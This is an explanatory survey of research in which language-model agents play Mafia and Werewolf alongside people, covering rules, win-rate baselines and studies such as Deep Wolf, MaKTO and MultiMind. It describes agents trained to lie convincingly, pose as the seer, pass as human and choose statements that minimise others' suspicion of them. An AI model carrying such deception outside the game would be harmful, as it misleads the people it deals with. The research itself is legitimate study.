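# Language-model agents playing live Mafia and Werewolf with human players

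## How the games work and what a mixed game can measure

Mafia is a hidden-role party game in which a few players who know one another's identities try to outlast a larger group who do not know whom to trust. Dmitry Davidoff devised it in the mid-1980s, when he was a psychology student at Moscow State University. In 1997 Andrew Plotkin created the Werewolf version, in which the hidden players are werewolves in a village. It differs from Mafia only in its theme and some of the special roles.

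Since 2023, researchers have had language-model agents play this game with people. Each agent is a program that sends the state of the game to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and turns the reply into a chat message or a vote. A mixed game has at least one human player and at least one agent.

### Roles, days and nights

A moderator or the game software deals every player a secret role. A minority are on the mafia side (the werewolf side in Werewolf) and learn who their partners are. Everyone else is on the village side and knows only their own role. Play then alternates between day and night. By day all living players talk, accuse and defend themselves, and then vote. Whoever gets the most votes leaves the game, and in many versions the others learn that player's role. By night the mafia secretly pick one villager to kill, and the rest find out in the morning.

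The village side wins by voting out every mafia member. The mafia side wins by reducing the village side until the two are equal in number (parity) or, under some rules, until the mafia outnumber the villagers. A dead player still wins or loses with their side. In *Mafia*, a mathematical study of the game, Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) explicitly assume that players do not care whether they survive as long as their group wins.

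Most versions also give a few villagers special powers. The seer, or detective, checks one player each night and learns which side that player is on. This knowledge is hard to use, because a seer who speaks up becomes the obvious next victim, and a werewolf can also claim to be the seer. The doctor, or bodyguard, protects one player from the night's attack. The witch has one antidote to save a victim and one poison to kill a player of their choice. Some games add a medium, who learns the side of the player just voted out, and a "possessed" human, who has no power but wins if the werewolves win, and often helps them by posing as the seer.

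Mafia and Werewolf are useful for studying deception because the mafia side can hardly win without it. *Ethical Considerations of Large Language Models in Game Playing* (2025) describes Werewolf as a game centred on intentional deception. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026), which compares Mafia transcripts by models with transcripts by people, uses the game because players can carry out their strategy only by communicating. The software also stores every role, so a researcher can check a claim such as "I am a villager" against the truth, which is rarely possible with lies in ordinary conversation. But because the rules permit lying and the mafia role requires it, a game can show how well an agent deceives when told to, and very little about whether it would deceive unprompted.

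### Seats, timing and disclosure

Experiments called "Mafia with humans and AI" can differ in ways that change what their numbers mean, and the most basic difference is how many of the players are agents. In *Time to Talk* (Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky, 2025), a single agent joined a group of people, so any suspicion of it came from humans. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put one person among seven agents, in 20 games of Werewolf with two werewolves, four villagers, a seer and a witch. With all eight players still in the game, agents cast seven of the eight votes. Whether the person survives therefore depends mainly on what the models treat as suspicious, and the games provide little evidence about how a human group would respond to a machine.

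The next choice is timing. In turn-based play, the game software decides who speaks next. He and colleagues shuffled the speaking order every round and required everyone, including the human, to follow it. In one of their sample games, the person, a villager, spoke sixth of eight. By then the seer had hinted that the night's information pointed to player 8, and two other players had asked to hear player 8's explanation. The person said that they suspected player 8 as well. The transcript doesn't show whether the person reached this judgement independently or echoed the others.

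In asynchronous chat any player may post at any moment, so staying silent is also a choice. Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What to Say*, point out that a quiet player can look uncooperative, while a player who reveals too much becomes a target for the werewolves. The 2026 edition of AIWolfDial, an annual contest for Werewolf-playing programs, has separate tracks for turn-based and asynchronous play. In the Turn-Based Track, the server gives each surviving agent one chance to speak per turn, in random order. In the Anytime Utterance Track, messages arrive in real time, and each agent may post at any point in a ten-minute day, up to four times.

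Evidence from games without human players suggests that the speaking format alone can change results considerably. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies*, ran several thousand Mafia games among copies of one small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and varied how players exchanged statements. When all players wrote their statements simultaneously, their votes identified mafia members more reliably than in silent games, at all nine combinations of table size and mafia count tested. When players spoke one after another, most of this advantage disappeared. Landslide votes were equally common in both formats, but they hit mafia at 1.08 times the chance rate with turn-taking, compared with 2.53 times with simultaneous statements. People may herd more or less than these agents, but it would still be unwise to pool results from turn-based and free-chat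 games without accounting for the format.

Studies can also differ in their disclosure condition, which is what players are told about the AI. Researchers can tell them exactly which players are AI, only that an AI is present, or nothing. In the study by Eckhaus and colleagues, players knew that one of them was an AI agent but not under which name. Players in this condition can try to identify the AI as well as the mafia. They might vote against someone for sounding like a machine, which has nothing to do with being mafia, or forgive an odd remark for the same reason. Telling players nothing removes that distraction but raises a problem of consent. It also makes their answers harder to interpret if they are later asked who the AI was, because they weren't looking for one. There is no reason to ask if players knew from the start which of them were AI.

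### Players and raters

Much of the human evaluation in this field involves no human players. *AIWolfDial 2025* (Kano, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest with a five-player track, which eight teams entered, and a 13-player track, which six of those teams also entered. Agents held every seat in both. Four human annotators reviewed 10 game logs per track and ranked the agents on whether their utterances were natural, fitted the context, stayed consistent, matched their game actions and expressed their assigned character. Teamwork was an extra criterion in the 13-player track.

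Annotators can catch problems that do not show up in win counts. In the 13-player logs, for example, Kano and colleagues saw players leave many questions addressed to them unanswered. But nobody is trying to talk an annotator into a bad vote, so a high rank for naturalness does not show that the agent could mislead a person who was also trying to win. Ratings and win rates can diverge. The contest entry mille, which used hand-written rules and no language model, ranked last on all five criteria of the five-player game. But as a plain villager it won 60% of its 30 games, a higher share than three of the seven other entries managed in that role.

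Kano and colleagues mention a game that mixes a human player with agents only as an interesting future demonstration. They note that agents sometimes took minutes to reply, which would have to change first. Tanaka and colleagues also had ten raters evaluate their agent by watching replays of six games each, knowing that AI agents had written all the dialogue. This is a reasonable way to judge whether a conversation flows, but it doesn't show whether someone playing in the game would have taken the agent for a person.

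### Four measures and their limits

Mixed games mostly report some combination of four measures.

Win rate by role is the share of games that a player's side won, counted separately for each role or side. It is a natural number to report but easy to misread, because a win belongs to a team and does not measure how well one player lied. A mafia member can tell a clumsy lie, leave the game on the first day and still win because a partner carried on alone. The mafia may also win without saying anything of note if the villagers vote one another out. Win rates also depend on who the teammates and opponents are. He and colleagues ran six line-ups of agents without people, under identical rules, and the village side won between 55% and 90% of games depending on which models held which roles. Small samples make win rates even harder to interpret. When their human participants played as werewolves,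 each time with an agent as the partner, the werewolf side won 8 games out of 10. That result is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%, and we cannot tell from the count how much the person or the partner contributed.

Votes received, the number of players who voted to eliminate someone, is a more individual measure. Researchers use it to measure suspicion, which is often reasonable for villagers' votes. The mafia, however, already know everyone's role and vote for whoever it is convenient to remove. A villager's vote may also depend more on night-time information than on anything the target said. In the sample game above, player 8, a werewolf, received six of the eight votes after the seer's hint, so it would be a mistake to attribute all six to poor lying. Votes also don't show whether the voter thought the player was mafia, thought the player was a machine, or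 just found the player annoying.

The identification rate is the share of human players who correctly name the agent after the game. It must be compared with the chance rate, the score that random guessing would give. With one agent at a table of seven, each person has six others to choose from, so the chance rate is one in six, or about 17%. At a table of twelve it is one in eleven, or about 9%. An identification rate near chance shows that people could not pick out the agent when asked. It does not show that they found the agent convincing, because they had spent the game looking for mafia rather than for the agent, and some may have named a human who typed strangely. A correct answer also does not establish when the player became suspicious or whether the suspicion affected any votes.

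Speaking behaviour covers how often a player posts, how long the messages are and how much time passes between them. Software can log all of this exactly. In turn-based play, though, the timing depends mostly on the software, and any cap on messages or words mostly determines the counts. In free chat, Eckhaus and colleagues found that the remaining players post more as others leave, so an agent that survives longer will look more talkative for that reason alone. These measures also leave out content, so an agent could match the human average without persuading anyone.

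### What random voting would produce

Win rates have another weakness, which we can see by calculating how often the village would win if nobody learned anything from the discussion. In this calculation, each day's vote removes a living player at random, the mafia kill one villager each night, and there are no special roles.

Theory gives some support to the assumption of random elimination. Braverman and colleagues proved that it is the villagers' best strategy when there are no detectives and players can announce messages simultaneously. Everyone names a number at the same moment, the sum picks a player, and all villagers vote for that player. The mafia cannot stop this while the villagers hold a majority. No other strategy does better in theory, because the mafia can behave exactly as villagers would until they have the numbers to win. Migdał (2010), in *A mathematical model of the Mafia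 game*, expressed the random game as a recurrence, a formula that calculates the odds for games with many players from the odds for games with fewer.

Write V(n, m) for the village side's chance of winning when a day begins with n living players, m of them mafia. The vote hits a mafia member with probability m/n and a villager otherwise, and the night then takes one more villager. So

V(n, m) = (m/n) × V(n−2, m−1) + ((n−m)/n) × V(n−2, m)

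with V equal to 1 when no mafia remain and 0 once the mafia have reached parity. For seven players with two mafia, it is easiest to start from the last day and work backwards.

- Three players, one mafia: the vote finds the mafia member one time in three. Otherwise one villager and one mafia member remain, which is parity. V(3, 1) = 1/3.
- Five players, one mafia: the vote succeeds at once with probability 1/5. Otherwise the night leaves three players. V(5, 1) = 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/3 = 7/15.
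- Five players, two mafia: a hit (2/5) leads to three players with one mafia member. A miss leaves two against two, and the mafia win. V(5, 2) = 2/5 × 1/3 = 2/15.
- Seven players, two mafia: V(7, 2) = 2/7 × 7/15 + 5/7 × 2/15 = 24/105 = 8/35, or about 23%.

Now add one villager.

- Four players, one mafia: a hit (1/4) wins. A miss leaves two villagers, the night takes one of them, and the mafia reach parity. V(4, 1) = 1/4.
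- Six players, one mafia: V(6, 1) = 1/6 + 5/6 × 1/4 = 3/8.
- Six players, two mafia: a hit (1/3) leads to four players with one mafia member. After a miss, the night leaves two against two. V(6, 2) = 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12.
- Eight players, two mafia: V(8, 2) = 1/4 × 3/8 + 3/4 × 1/12 = 5/32, or about 16%.

The extra villager puts the village at a disadvantage. It lowers the chance that a random first vote eliminates a mafia member from two in seven to two in eight, and it doesn't add a day, because both games allow at most three votes before the mafia reach parity.

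The rule for ending the game matters just as much. If the mafia must outnumber the villagers, an even-sized table can get one more vote with the sides level, and the village may still win it. An odd-sized table gets nothing from the change, because whenever a vote leaves the sides level the night kill breaks the tie at once. Running the recurrence under both rules, always with two mafia, gives these village win rates:

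| Players | Mafia win at parity | Mafia must outnumber |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8/35 (23%) | 8/35 (23%) |
| 8 | 5/32 (16%) | 29/64 (45%) |
| 9 | 94/315 (30%) | 94/315 (30%) |
| 10 | 69/320 (22%) | 65/128 (51%) |

A village side that wins 30% of its games has beaten chance with seven players, but has done far worse than chance with eight if the mafia must outnumber the villagers to win. He and colleagues end the game at parity, while in the *Time to Talk* prompts, the mafia's goal is to outnumber the bystanders, and that study's games had 7 to 12 players. The opening phase also matters, because an eight-player game that begins at night has seven players left by the first vote.

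The mix of roles has an even larger effect. Replacing one of the two mafia at a table of seven with a villager raises the village side's chance of winning from 23% to 54%. Braverman and colleagues showed that in a big game without detectives, a mafia roughly as large as the square root of the number of players is enough for even odds. With a single detective, the mafia must make up a fixed fraction of all players to keep the odds even. Raw win rates therefore cannot be compared across games with different table sizes, end rules or roles, and a gap between two papers' percentages may not reflect any difference between their agents.

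One remedy is to score votes instead of games. Huang and Xiao compare each elimination with the mafia's share of the players then alive (2/7 for the first vote at a table of seven), which is the chance that a random vote would hit the mafia, and estimate how far the group departs from it. This puts tables of different sizes on one scale, but the random baseline doesn't predict how players would vote without talking. Their silent agents did worse than random in six of the nine settings, possibly because the mafia could use the published voting record to coordinate. People have their own habits too, so measuring an agent's effect on a human table would also require games under the same rules with a person in the agent's seat.

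## The first agents at human tables, 2023 to 2024

Shibata, Miki and Nakamura presented Deep Wolf in *Playing the Werewolf game with artificial intelligence for language understanding* (2023). By their account, it was the first program to play Werewolf with people in ordinary language. It played five-player games with four people in a text chat. Each game had a werewolf, a seer, two villagers and a "betrayer", also called the possessed.

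### Deep Wolf

Deep Wolf could read conversations but could not write messages. The researchers trained its language model, a version of Longformer with about 140 million parameters, as a value network, which takes in text and outputs a single number estimating the chance of winning from a given point in the game.

The training material came from 48 games that 15 people had played in Japanese without any AI. Shibata and colleagues picked 32, half of them village wins, machine-translated them into English and corrected the grammar by hand. They then rewrote each game from the viewpoint of each of the five players, hiding what that player could not have known, and renumbered the other four players in all 24 possible orders. This produced 3,840 logs of the same 32 games.

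Deep Wolf chose each message from about 100 sentences that people had written in the same role. It added each sentence to the conversation so far and posted the one for which the network estimated the highest chance of winning. It chose its votes and night actions in the same way. The people could post in any order, and a hand-written rule decided when the program joined in. On the first day it posted when three different players had written since its last message, and on the second day when one player had.

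The researchers published a game that Deep Wolf won as the werewolf. On the first day it twice posted the same odd remark about hanging players at random, changing only the number of the player it took for the betrayer. One villager called Deep Wolf suspicious and voted to eliminate it, but the group voted that villager out. On the second day three players remained, and the seer, who had checked Deep Wolf overnight, announced that it was the werewolf. The human betrayer then came forward and proposed to Deep Wolf that they outvote the seer, which they did.

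The win rates by role were as follows.

| | Werewolf | Seer | Betrayer | Villager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, all-human games | 41% | 62% | 40% | 60% |
| People, games with Deep Wolf | 52% | 60% | 45% | 55% |
| Deep Wolf | 29% | 25% | 44% | 56% |

Shibata and colleagues conclude that Deep Wolf matched people as a villager or betrayer and was significantly worse as a werewolf or seer. They do not say how many games it played, but the win rates imply at least 29: seven as the werewolf (29%), four as the seer (25%), and nine in each of the other two roles (44% and 56%). The total was probably not much above 50, because the team had about 100 game logs at the time of writing and 48 were from all-human games. If Deep Wolf played only the minimum number of games, its one win in four as the seer is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 1% to 81%, and its two in seven as the werewolf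 with 4% to 71%. Both ranges include the human average, so the shortfall could be due to chance.

We would also expect this pattern from an agent that contributes little. A seer has to make the others believe a report, and a lone werewolf has to survive two votes. A villager can rely on teammates, and the village side would win 47% of games at a table of this size by random voting alone. We can therefore learn very little about the agent from its 56% win rate as a villager, alongside people who won 55%.

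### An agent that learns to choose among its own ideas

By October 2023, when Xu, Yu and colleagues released *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, a general-purpose model could write the messages itself. Their agent used OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. Such a model falls into patterns that regular opponents can learn, and the team wanted to solve this problem.

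Xu and colleagues give the example of a game in which only a werewolf, the seer and the doctor are still alive, and all three know who is who. The werewolf wins by killing either of the others that night, unless the doctor protects the target. In ten independent attempts, gpt-3.5-turbo attacked the doctor nine times. A doctor who had noticed this pattern could protect themself every time and block about nine attacks in ten. If the werewolf picked a target at random, no doctor could block more than half the attacks on average. Xu and colleagues attribute this bias to the model's training data. They saw similar caution elsewhere, such as in werewolves who always tried to stay unnoticed and seers who hesitated to share what they knew.

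The agent therefore separates proposing a move from choosing one. It first sorts what it knows into facts, probable truths and probable lies. Votes, announcements and its own night actions count as facts. For every other player, the model guesses a role and gives a confidence from 5 to 10. A suspected villager gets a reliability score equal to that confidence, and a suspected werewolf gets 11 minus the confidence. Statements count as probably true only if the speaker scores above 6, which a suspected werewolf never does. The agent also drops any statement it never cites as evidence for a guess.

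The language model then generates three possible moves with different strategies. In one example, a werewolf could pose as the seer and accuse the player who was probably the real one, steer suspicion towards two other players, or hang back and listen. A small neural network, the policy, assigns each option a probability and draws one. Xu and colleagues trained the policy by reinforcement learning, in which a program plays many games and learns to make rewarded choices more often. A win added 100 points to the score and a loss subtracted 100, while events such as a successful night kill changed it by at most 5.

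The method corrects the model's habits by basing the reward on who wins, so the policy can learn to favour a move that the language model would seldom pick by itself. The policy also draws from a set of probabilities, so it can vary its choice when a fixed one would give it away. Training used no human games. The learning agent took four of the seven seats, and the other three went to its earlier versions or to model-driven players with set styles, such as a quiet follower and an aggressive accuser.

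For the human test, Xu and colleagues recruited 80 people. Each person played ten games in a row with six copies of one agent. Every game had two werewolves, a seer, a doctor and three villagers. One group of 20 played with the full agent. The other three groups played with a version without the trained policy, a version that also lacked the varied candidates, or the plain model. Half of each group played as werewolves and half on the villagers' side, so each figure for people in the table below comes from ten people and 100 games. The researchers then repeated the games with their full agent in the person's seat.

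| Who held the seventh seat | Six full agents | Six without the policy | Six without policy or varied candidates | Six plain models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, village side | 27% | 36% | 35% | 42% |
| Full agent, village side | 30% | 39% | 41% | 46% |
| Person, werewolf side | 63% | 71% | 75% | 80% |
| Full agent, werewolf side | 70% | 77% | 78% | 84% |

People won least often against the full agent, which Xu and colleagues take as evidence that its play is harder to exploit. The comparison is slightly confounded, because a person on the village side also had four copies of the agent as teammates, so weaker versions of the agent made both the werewolves and the person's teammates worse.

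The agent also won more often than the average person in all eight comparisons, and Xu and colleagues conclude that it was the stronger player in this setting. No single gap is convincing, because even the largest is only 7 percentage points, and two equally good players would differ by at least that much about three times in ten over 100 games each. Together the eight gaps average 4.5 points, which is right at the edge of what luck could explain if all the games were independent. The games were not independent, because each person played ten of them.

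The agent also had an advantage over the human player. The others at the table all ran on the same language model, and the agent had trained with players of that kind, while the human had to get used to how they talked.

The werewolf win rates are less impressive than they look. Six players usually remain after the first night, and the village side would then win about 8% of games under random voting, or about 13% if a doctor also protects a random player each night. Werewolves would therefore win roughly 87% of games with a doctor even without useful discussion, which is more than any werewolf win rate in the table. Discussion clearly helped the village side. When Xu and colleagues made several agents stay silent in games against the full agent, those agents won 4% to 6% of their games on the village side, compared with 16% to 30% when they could speak.

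The human players knew that the other six players were AI, and after every game they saw all the roles and secret actions. This makes the test harder for the agent in one way, because a person who plays the same program ten times in a row has a fair chance of finding its weak spots. But a person may also argue differently with six programs than with six people, or care less about persuading them. The results suggest that the agent wins about as often as a person when all the other players are AI, but they don't show that it would do so among people.

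### One agent among six people

Xu and colleagues later reversed the arrangement by placing one agent among human players. They divided 140 people into 20 teams of seven, and each team played 30 games in random order. The full agent replaced one person in ten of those games, the plain model replaced one person in another ten, and the remaining ten had no AI player. Each agent played 100 games on each side. The researchers told everyone in the consent form that AI agents would take part and might lie.

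This design is much better for judging an agent in human company, and the all-human games provide a baseline under identical rules. But one of the published games shows how much a shared win can hide. Two people were the werewolves, and the AI player was the doctor. On the first day, the human seer accused one of the werewolves. The other werewolf claimed to be the real seer and, in the same message, vouched for the AI player. The AI player promptly sided with that werewolf and urged everyone to vote out the true seer, citing the werewolf's support as a reason. One human villager wondered whether the two were partners "or just stupid".

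The village voted out the accused werewolf anyway. That night the AI player used its power to protect the surviving werewolf. The next day the seer pointed out that the game would already be over if both werewolves were still alive, so the player they had voted out must have been one. The AI player agreed, voted with the others, and the village side won. The game counts as a win for the AI player, although its teammates won despite its play on the first day.

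### A separate module for reasoning

In *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf* (February 2024), Wu, Zhu and colleagues described the same credulity as a general fault of language models in this game. They found that the models put too much trust in anyone who claimed to be the seer or the witch. Models playing as werewolves also gave themselves away. Xu and colleagues had seen this too, and suspected that a model that reasons as a werewolf and speaks as a villager in the same reply can mix up the two.

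Wu and colleagues had ten people who knew Werewolf well judge speeches that models had written for positions taken from real games. When the models wrote as a werewolf, 25% of GPT-3.5's speeches were free of obvious errors, such as admitting to being a werewolf, compared with 67% of GPT-4's.

Their agent uses language models to process and write speeches, and a separate network to make strategic decisions. One language model, the Listener, condenses each speech into a list of claims, for example that player 3 says they are the seer and suspects player 8. It does not judge whether the claims are true. The separate network, the Thinker, combines these lists with the record of votes and deaths to decide whom to vote for, how to use any special power and what to claim in the next speech. Another language model, the Presenter, writes the speech. The Listener then reads the draft, and if the content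 does not match the Thinker's instructions, the Presenter writes another.

The Thinker can call for a claim that no language model proposed, whereas the trained policy in the agent by Xu and colleagues could only choose among moves its language model proposed. The Thinker learned partly by imitating people in about 18,800 recorded games from Fanlang, an online Werewolf platform, and partly by playing against earlier versions of itself. The werewolf side was much harder to train, so it got five rounds of training for every round on the village side. It also earned reward for leading the village side's networks to predict that a werewolf was innocent. When Wu and colleagues let the weight on imitation fall to zero, the werewolves stopped posing as the seer, because passing for an ordinary villager was easier to learn.

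The Thinker identified werewolves more accurately than the language models alone. Wu and colleagues took 300 recorded games, stopped each one at the first vote of every day, and asked each system, from a villager's viewpoint, which player was most likely a werewolf. The Thinker came closest to the accuracy of the real villagers. Its accuracy rose from one day to the next, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to become less accurate as the number of speeches grew.

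Thirteen people then played 200 games with the finished agents. Each game had one person and eight agents, who played as three werewolves, three villagers, a seer, a witch and a hunter, who can shoot someone when leaving the game. Four agents used GPT-4 for listening and speaking, and the other four used a much smaller 6-billion-parameter model that Wu and colleagues had fine-tuned on the Fanlang speeches. All eight had the Thinker. The researchers left out the weaker agents because their werewolves gave away their role so often that the games were no fun for people.

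| | All games | Village side | Werewolf side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the Thinker | 46.9% | 37.3% | 65.0% |
| Small model with the Thinker | 45.3% | 36.0% | 62.6% |
| People | 40.5% | 35.3% | 59.4% |

The first column understates how well people did, because every kind of player won more often as a werewolf and people had that role less often. Calculating from the three columns, people were werewolves in about 22% of their games and the agents in about 35%. If everyone had been a werewolf in a third of their games, as the mix of roles implies, people would have won about 43% of their games and the two kinds of agent 45% and 47%. On the village side, people's win rate was within 2 percentage points of both kinds of agent. The gap was wider on the werewolf side, but people played only about 43 games as werewolves.

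The win rates cannot show whether the agents had weaknesses that people could exploit, though Wu and colleagues infer from the lack of a human advantage that they had none. A person on the village side shared every win and loss with five AI teammates, so even someone who clearly outplayed them would have had a barely higher win rate.

Wu and colleagues also report that people saw through werewolves that had fooled other models. Werewolves of these two kinds won between 74% and 81% of their games when AI held all nine seats, but 65% and 63% with one person at the table. The researchers say people often found the AI werewolves suspicious, partly because they tended to vote as a bloc. That is plausible, and villagers could learn to look for bloc voting, but the researchers give no count of how often this happened. The all-AI tables also included weaker agents without the Thinker, such as a version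 of GPT-4 that was overcautious about voting and using its powers on the village side. Removing these easy opponents would have lowered the werewolves' win rate even without a person in the game.

In the Fanlang recordings, where people held all nine seats and spoke aloud, werewolves won 51% of games. They won more often at the tables with eight agents, which may mean that the agents played the village side less well than people do. The comparison is rough, though, because the players' skill and way of talking also differed.

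### What fixed speaking turns left untested

By early 2024 it was reasonable to believe that a program built around a language model could follow a whole game with people and win about as often as they did, at least when other programs filled most of the seats. There was much less reason to think that it could deceive a group of people. None of the three studies asked players to identify the AI, though Shibata and colleagues suggested studying how people's strategy changes when they must also do this. Wu and colleagues left games with one agent and eight people for later because human players' behaviour varies so much.

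Two of the three teams also set when their agents could talk. In the games by Xu and colleagues, each living player spoke exactly once a day, in numerical order. Wu and colleagues varied the starting player and the direction of turns, but nobody could interrupt. An agent under such rules never has to judge whether an accusation needs an immediate answer or whether another message would look too eager.

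A fixed speaking order can even make a lie safer. Xu and colleagues describe a werewolf agent that falsely claimed to be the seer and accused an innocent player. Its stated reasoning was that it spoke last before the vote and that nobody else had claimed the role. They praise the agent's timing, but the speaking order was set by the rules. In an open chat, the real seer could have objected within seconds.

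Deep Wolf played in a chat where people posted freely, so it had to decide when to post, a simple form of the problem that later agents faced in asynchronous chat. Its rule counted only how many others had posted and ignored what they had written. In the published game, when the villager called it suspicious, Deep Wolf waited for another player to post and then repeated its remark about hanging players at random.

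## Agents trained to win and to avoid votes, 2025 to 2026

Xu and colleagues mainly rewarded their agent for winning. The agents in four later studies still spoke in fixed turns, but they learned from more immediate consequences of what they said: how many players voted for them, how much the others seemed to suspect them, or how the next speaker would probably reply. Three of the four studies tested their agents in games with people.

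### MaKTO: labelling single moves

In *Multi-agent KTO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to play nine-player Werewolf in Chinese. Each game has three werewolves, three ordinary villagers, a seer, a witch and a guard (another name for the doctor). The werewolves win by removing either all the ordinary villagers or all three special roles. The agent, MaKTO, is a single model that reasons, talks and votes, whereas Wu and colleagues used a separate network for strategy.

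The model, a version of Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, first learned to imitate people. Seventeen experienced players recorded 331 games and wrote down the reasons for their night actions, speeches and votes, and the model learned to write out such reasoning before acting. Before a speech, for example, it wrote down which role it would present, which role it would assign to each of the other players, and whom it would try to get voted out. Its training also covered the game's jargon, such as "goldwater" for a player whom the seer has found innocent.

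Imitation has a limit because good players make mistakes and even a winning side makes bad moves. The model therefore then played with a mixed pool of other models, and Ye and colleagues sorted individual moves from these games into good and bad. They judged night actions and votes by rules of thumb, such as that a witch should poison a werewolf and a villager should not abstain. A stronger model such as GPT-4o checked whether speeches contradicted the facts of the game.

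They also judged speeches by the votes that followed. A werewolf's speech was good if the werewolf survived the vote, and bad if the werewolf was voted out or received votes from more than half of the villagers. A villager's speech was good if nobody voted for that villager. Votes received thus became a training target, and a truthful seer got a bad label when the group wrongly voted them out.

Many methods of preference training need pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better than the other. A game rarely supplies such pairs, because each situation comes up once and the player makes one move. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), the method behind MaKTO's name, needs only a single response and a label. For a situation x and a response y, it first calculates how much more likely the response has become since this training began:

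r = log (probability of y given x under the current model / probability under the starting model)

It then compares r with z, a measure of how far the current model as a whole has drifted from the starting one. The value of the response is

0.7 × σ(β(r − z)) if the response is good

1.0 × σ(β(z − r)) if the response is bad

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how sharply it does so. Training raises this value, so good responses become more likely and bad ones less likely. Because σ flattens out at both ends, a response that has already moved a long way in the right direction has little further effect. The training set had 12,000 good responses and 8,000 bad ones, and the two weights nearly cancel this imbalance (0.7 × 12,000 = 8,400).

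Ye and colleagues also tried a simpler rule, which labelled every move by a winner as good and every move by a loser as bad. In a smaller version of the model, training on these labels lowered the win rate from 50% after imitation alone to 46%, averaged over a fixed set of agents. Training on the move-by-move labels instead raised it to 55%.

### MaKTO against experienced players

Fourteen people, each with more than 1,000 games of experience, played 20 games against MaKTO, with copies of the agent filling one side and people filling the other. MaKTO won 12 games, 5 of 10 as the village side and 7 of 10 as the werewolves. Ye and colleagues report this as a 60% win rate, but the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%. People won 5 games as werewolves and 3 as villagers, so MaKTO won two more games than they did in each role.

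One published game shows how the agents responded to human deception. The three werewolves, all played by people, attacked one of their own, player 7, on the first night, and the witch used her antidote to save him. The next day the real seer, a copy of MaKTO, spoke first and very briefly. Player 7 then claimed to be the seer in a longer speech that told the witch and the guard what to do. The witch found player 7 more convincing because the real seer had ignored both roles. Another agent noticed that player 7 had discussed what he would do as a werewolf posing as the seer, and argued that a real seer would not think that way.

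Three of the six copies of MaKTO voted against the real seer and three against player 7. The three werewolves, played by people, also voted against the seer, so deceiving half the agents was enough to vote the seer out. On the second night the guard protected the witch from an attack, and the next day the witch admitted her mistake and turned against player 7. The village side voted him out and eventually won.

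In another 30 games, two to seven people played with a random mix of MaKTO, GPT-4o, the imitation-only model and an agent built on the design by Wu and colleagues. MaKTO won 61.8% of the time (± 8.3 percentage points), while people averaged 54%. MaKTO's figures match 21 wins in 34 seats, with 8.3 points as one standard error. Its lead over the average person is smaller than one standard error, so it could easily be luck.

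### What the blind test measured

In both sets of games, each person judged whether each of the other participants was a human or an AI. People recognised MaKTO as an AI in 48.9% of judgements, the imitation-only model in 53.0%, the agent based on Wu and colleagues' design in 76.1% and GPT-4o in 76.6%.

Each judgement has only two possible answers, so random guessing would give 50%. The chance rate is much lower when players must name the one agent at a table, as in the study by Eckhaus and colleagues. Ye and colleagues conclude that MaKTO passed a specialised Turing test, but 50% is the right benchmark only if people also call about half of the real humans AI. If they did so for only 20% of humans, calling MaKTO an AI 49% of the time would show that they could tell it from a person fairly well. The published results cover the four kinds of agent but not the humans, so we can't tell how often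 people mistook humans for AI.

The comparison between agents avoids this problem. MaKTO was clearly harder to recognise as an AI than GPT-4o. Most of the difference was already there after imitation training, so MaKTO probably sounded human mainly because it copied experienced players, and learning to avoid votes added little.

Ye and colleagues say the players didn't know beforehand that AI would take part. This can't have stayed true for long if the players answered the question after each game, because anyone who had answered it once would expect AI players the next time. Fourteen people filled at least 150 seats across the 50 games, an average of more than ten each.

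### MultiMind: choosing statements that lower suspicion

*MultiMind* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives its agent a model of what the other players believe. The agent plays One Night Ultimate Werewolf, which has one night, one day and one vote. The five-player version used in the paper has a werewolf, a seer, a robber, a troublemaker and an insomniac. At night, the seer can look at another player's card, the robber can swap cards with another player, and the troublemaker can swap the cards of two other players. The insomniac checks their own card at the end of the night. Because of the swaps, players can change roles, and even sides, without knowing it.

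After three rounds of discussion, everyone votes. The village side wins if the werewolf is among the players with the most votes, which would happen about 29% of the time if everyone voted at random.

MultiMind prepares each statement in four steps:

1. A language model reduces what each player says to short records of who said what about whom. The possible actions are supporting a player, suspecting a player, or assigning a player one of the five roles. When people play, other programs also label their facial expressions and tones of voice with emotions such as happy, angry or afraid.
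2. A small network reads these records and estimates how strongly each player suspects each of the others of being the werewolf.
3. A search program tries out combinations of up to three actions, together with a facial expression and a tone of voice. For each one, the network predicts how everyone's suspicions would change.
4. The language model turns the best combination into a spoken-style message. The chosen emotions appear beside it as text labels.

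If B(j, i) is the probability that player j believes the agent i is the werewolf, the search maximises

R = −Σ B(j, i), summed over all players j other than the agent.

After 500 attempts, the agent uses the combination with the highest R, which should leave it under the least suspicion. R does not include winning, and it is defined the same way for both sides. A village agent could therefore score well by saying harmless things that don't help anyone find the werewolf. This does not seem to have held MultiMind back, because it had the highest village win rate (44%) in a 400-game tournament among five kinds of agent.

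Zhang and colleagues first trained the network that predicts suspicion on 5,000 games among language models, asking every model after each speech whom it suspected. For the games with people, they trained the network further on 184 recorded human games. Where the recordings lacked notes on what a player was thinking, they used GPT-4o to fill in a guess, so part of what the network learned about human suspicion came from another model.

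### Eight people and 80 votes

Eight volunteers each played ten games with four AI players drawn at random from MultiMind and four other agents. Each volunteer sat alone at a computer that recorded their face and voice. One of the four other agents, ReAct, is a plain language model that reasons before it acts. The remaining three, the Belief agent and two "instructed" agents, came from an earlier project. The RL-instructed agent had learned through reinforcement learning which discussion tactic to use.

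| Player | Win rate | All votes received per game | Votes from the person | Votes from each other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 40.0% | 0.90 | – | 0.23 |
| ReAct | 26.2% | 1.18 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Belief | 34.8% | 1.16 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| LLM-instructed | 33.8% | 1.03 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| RL-instructed | 40.6% | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
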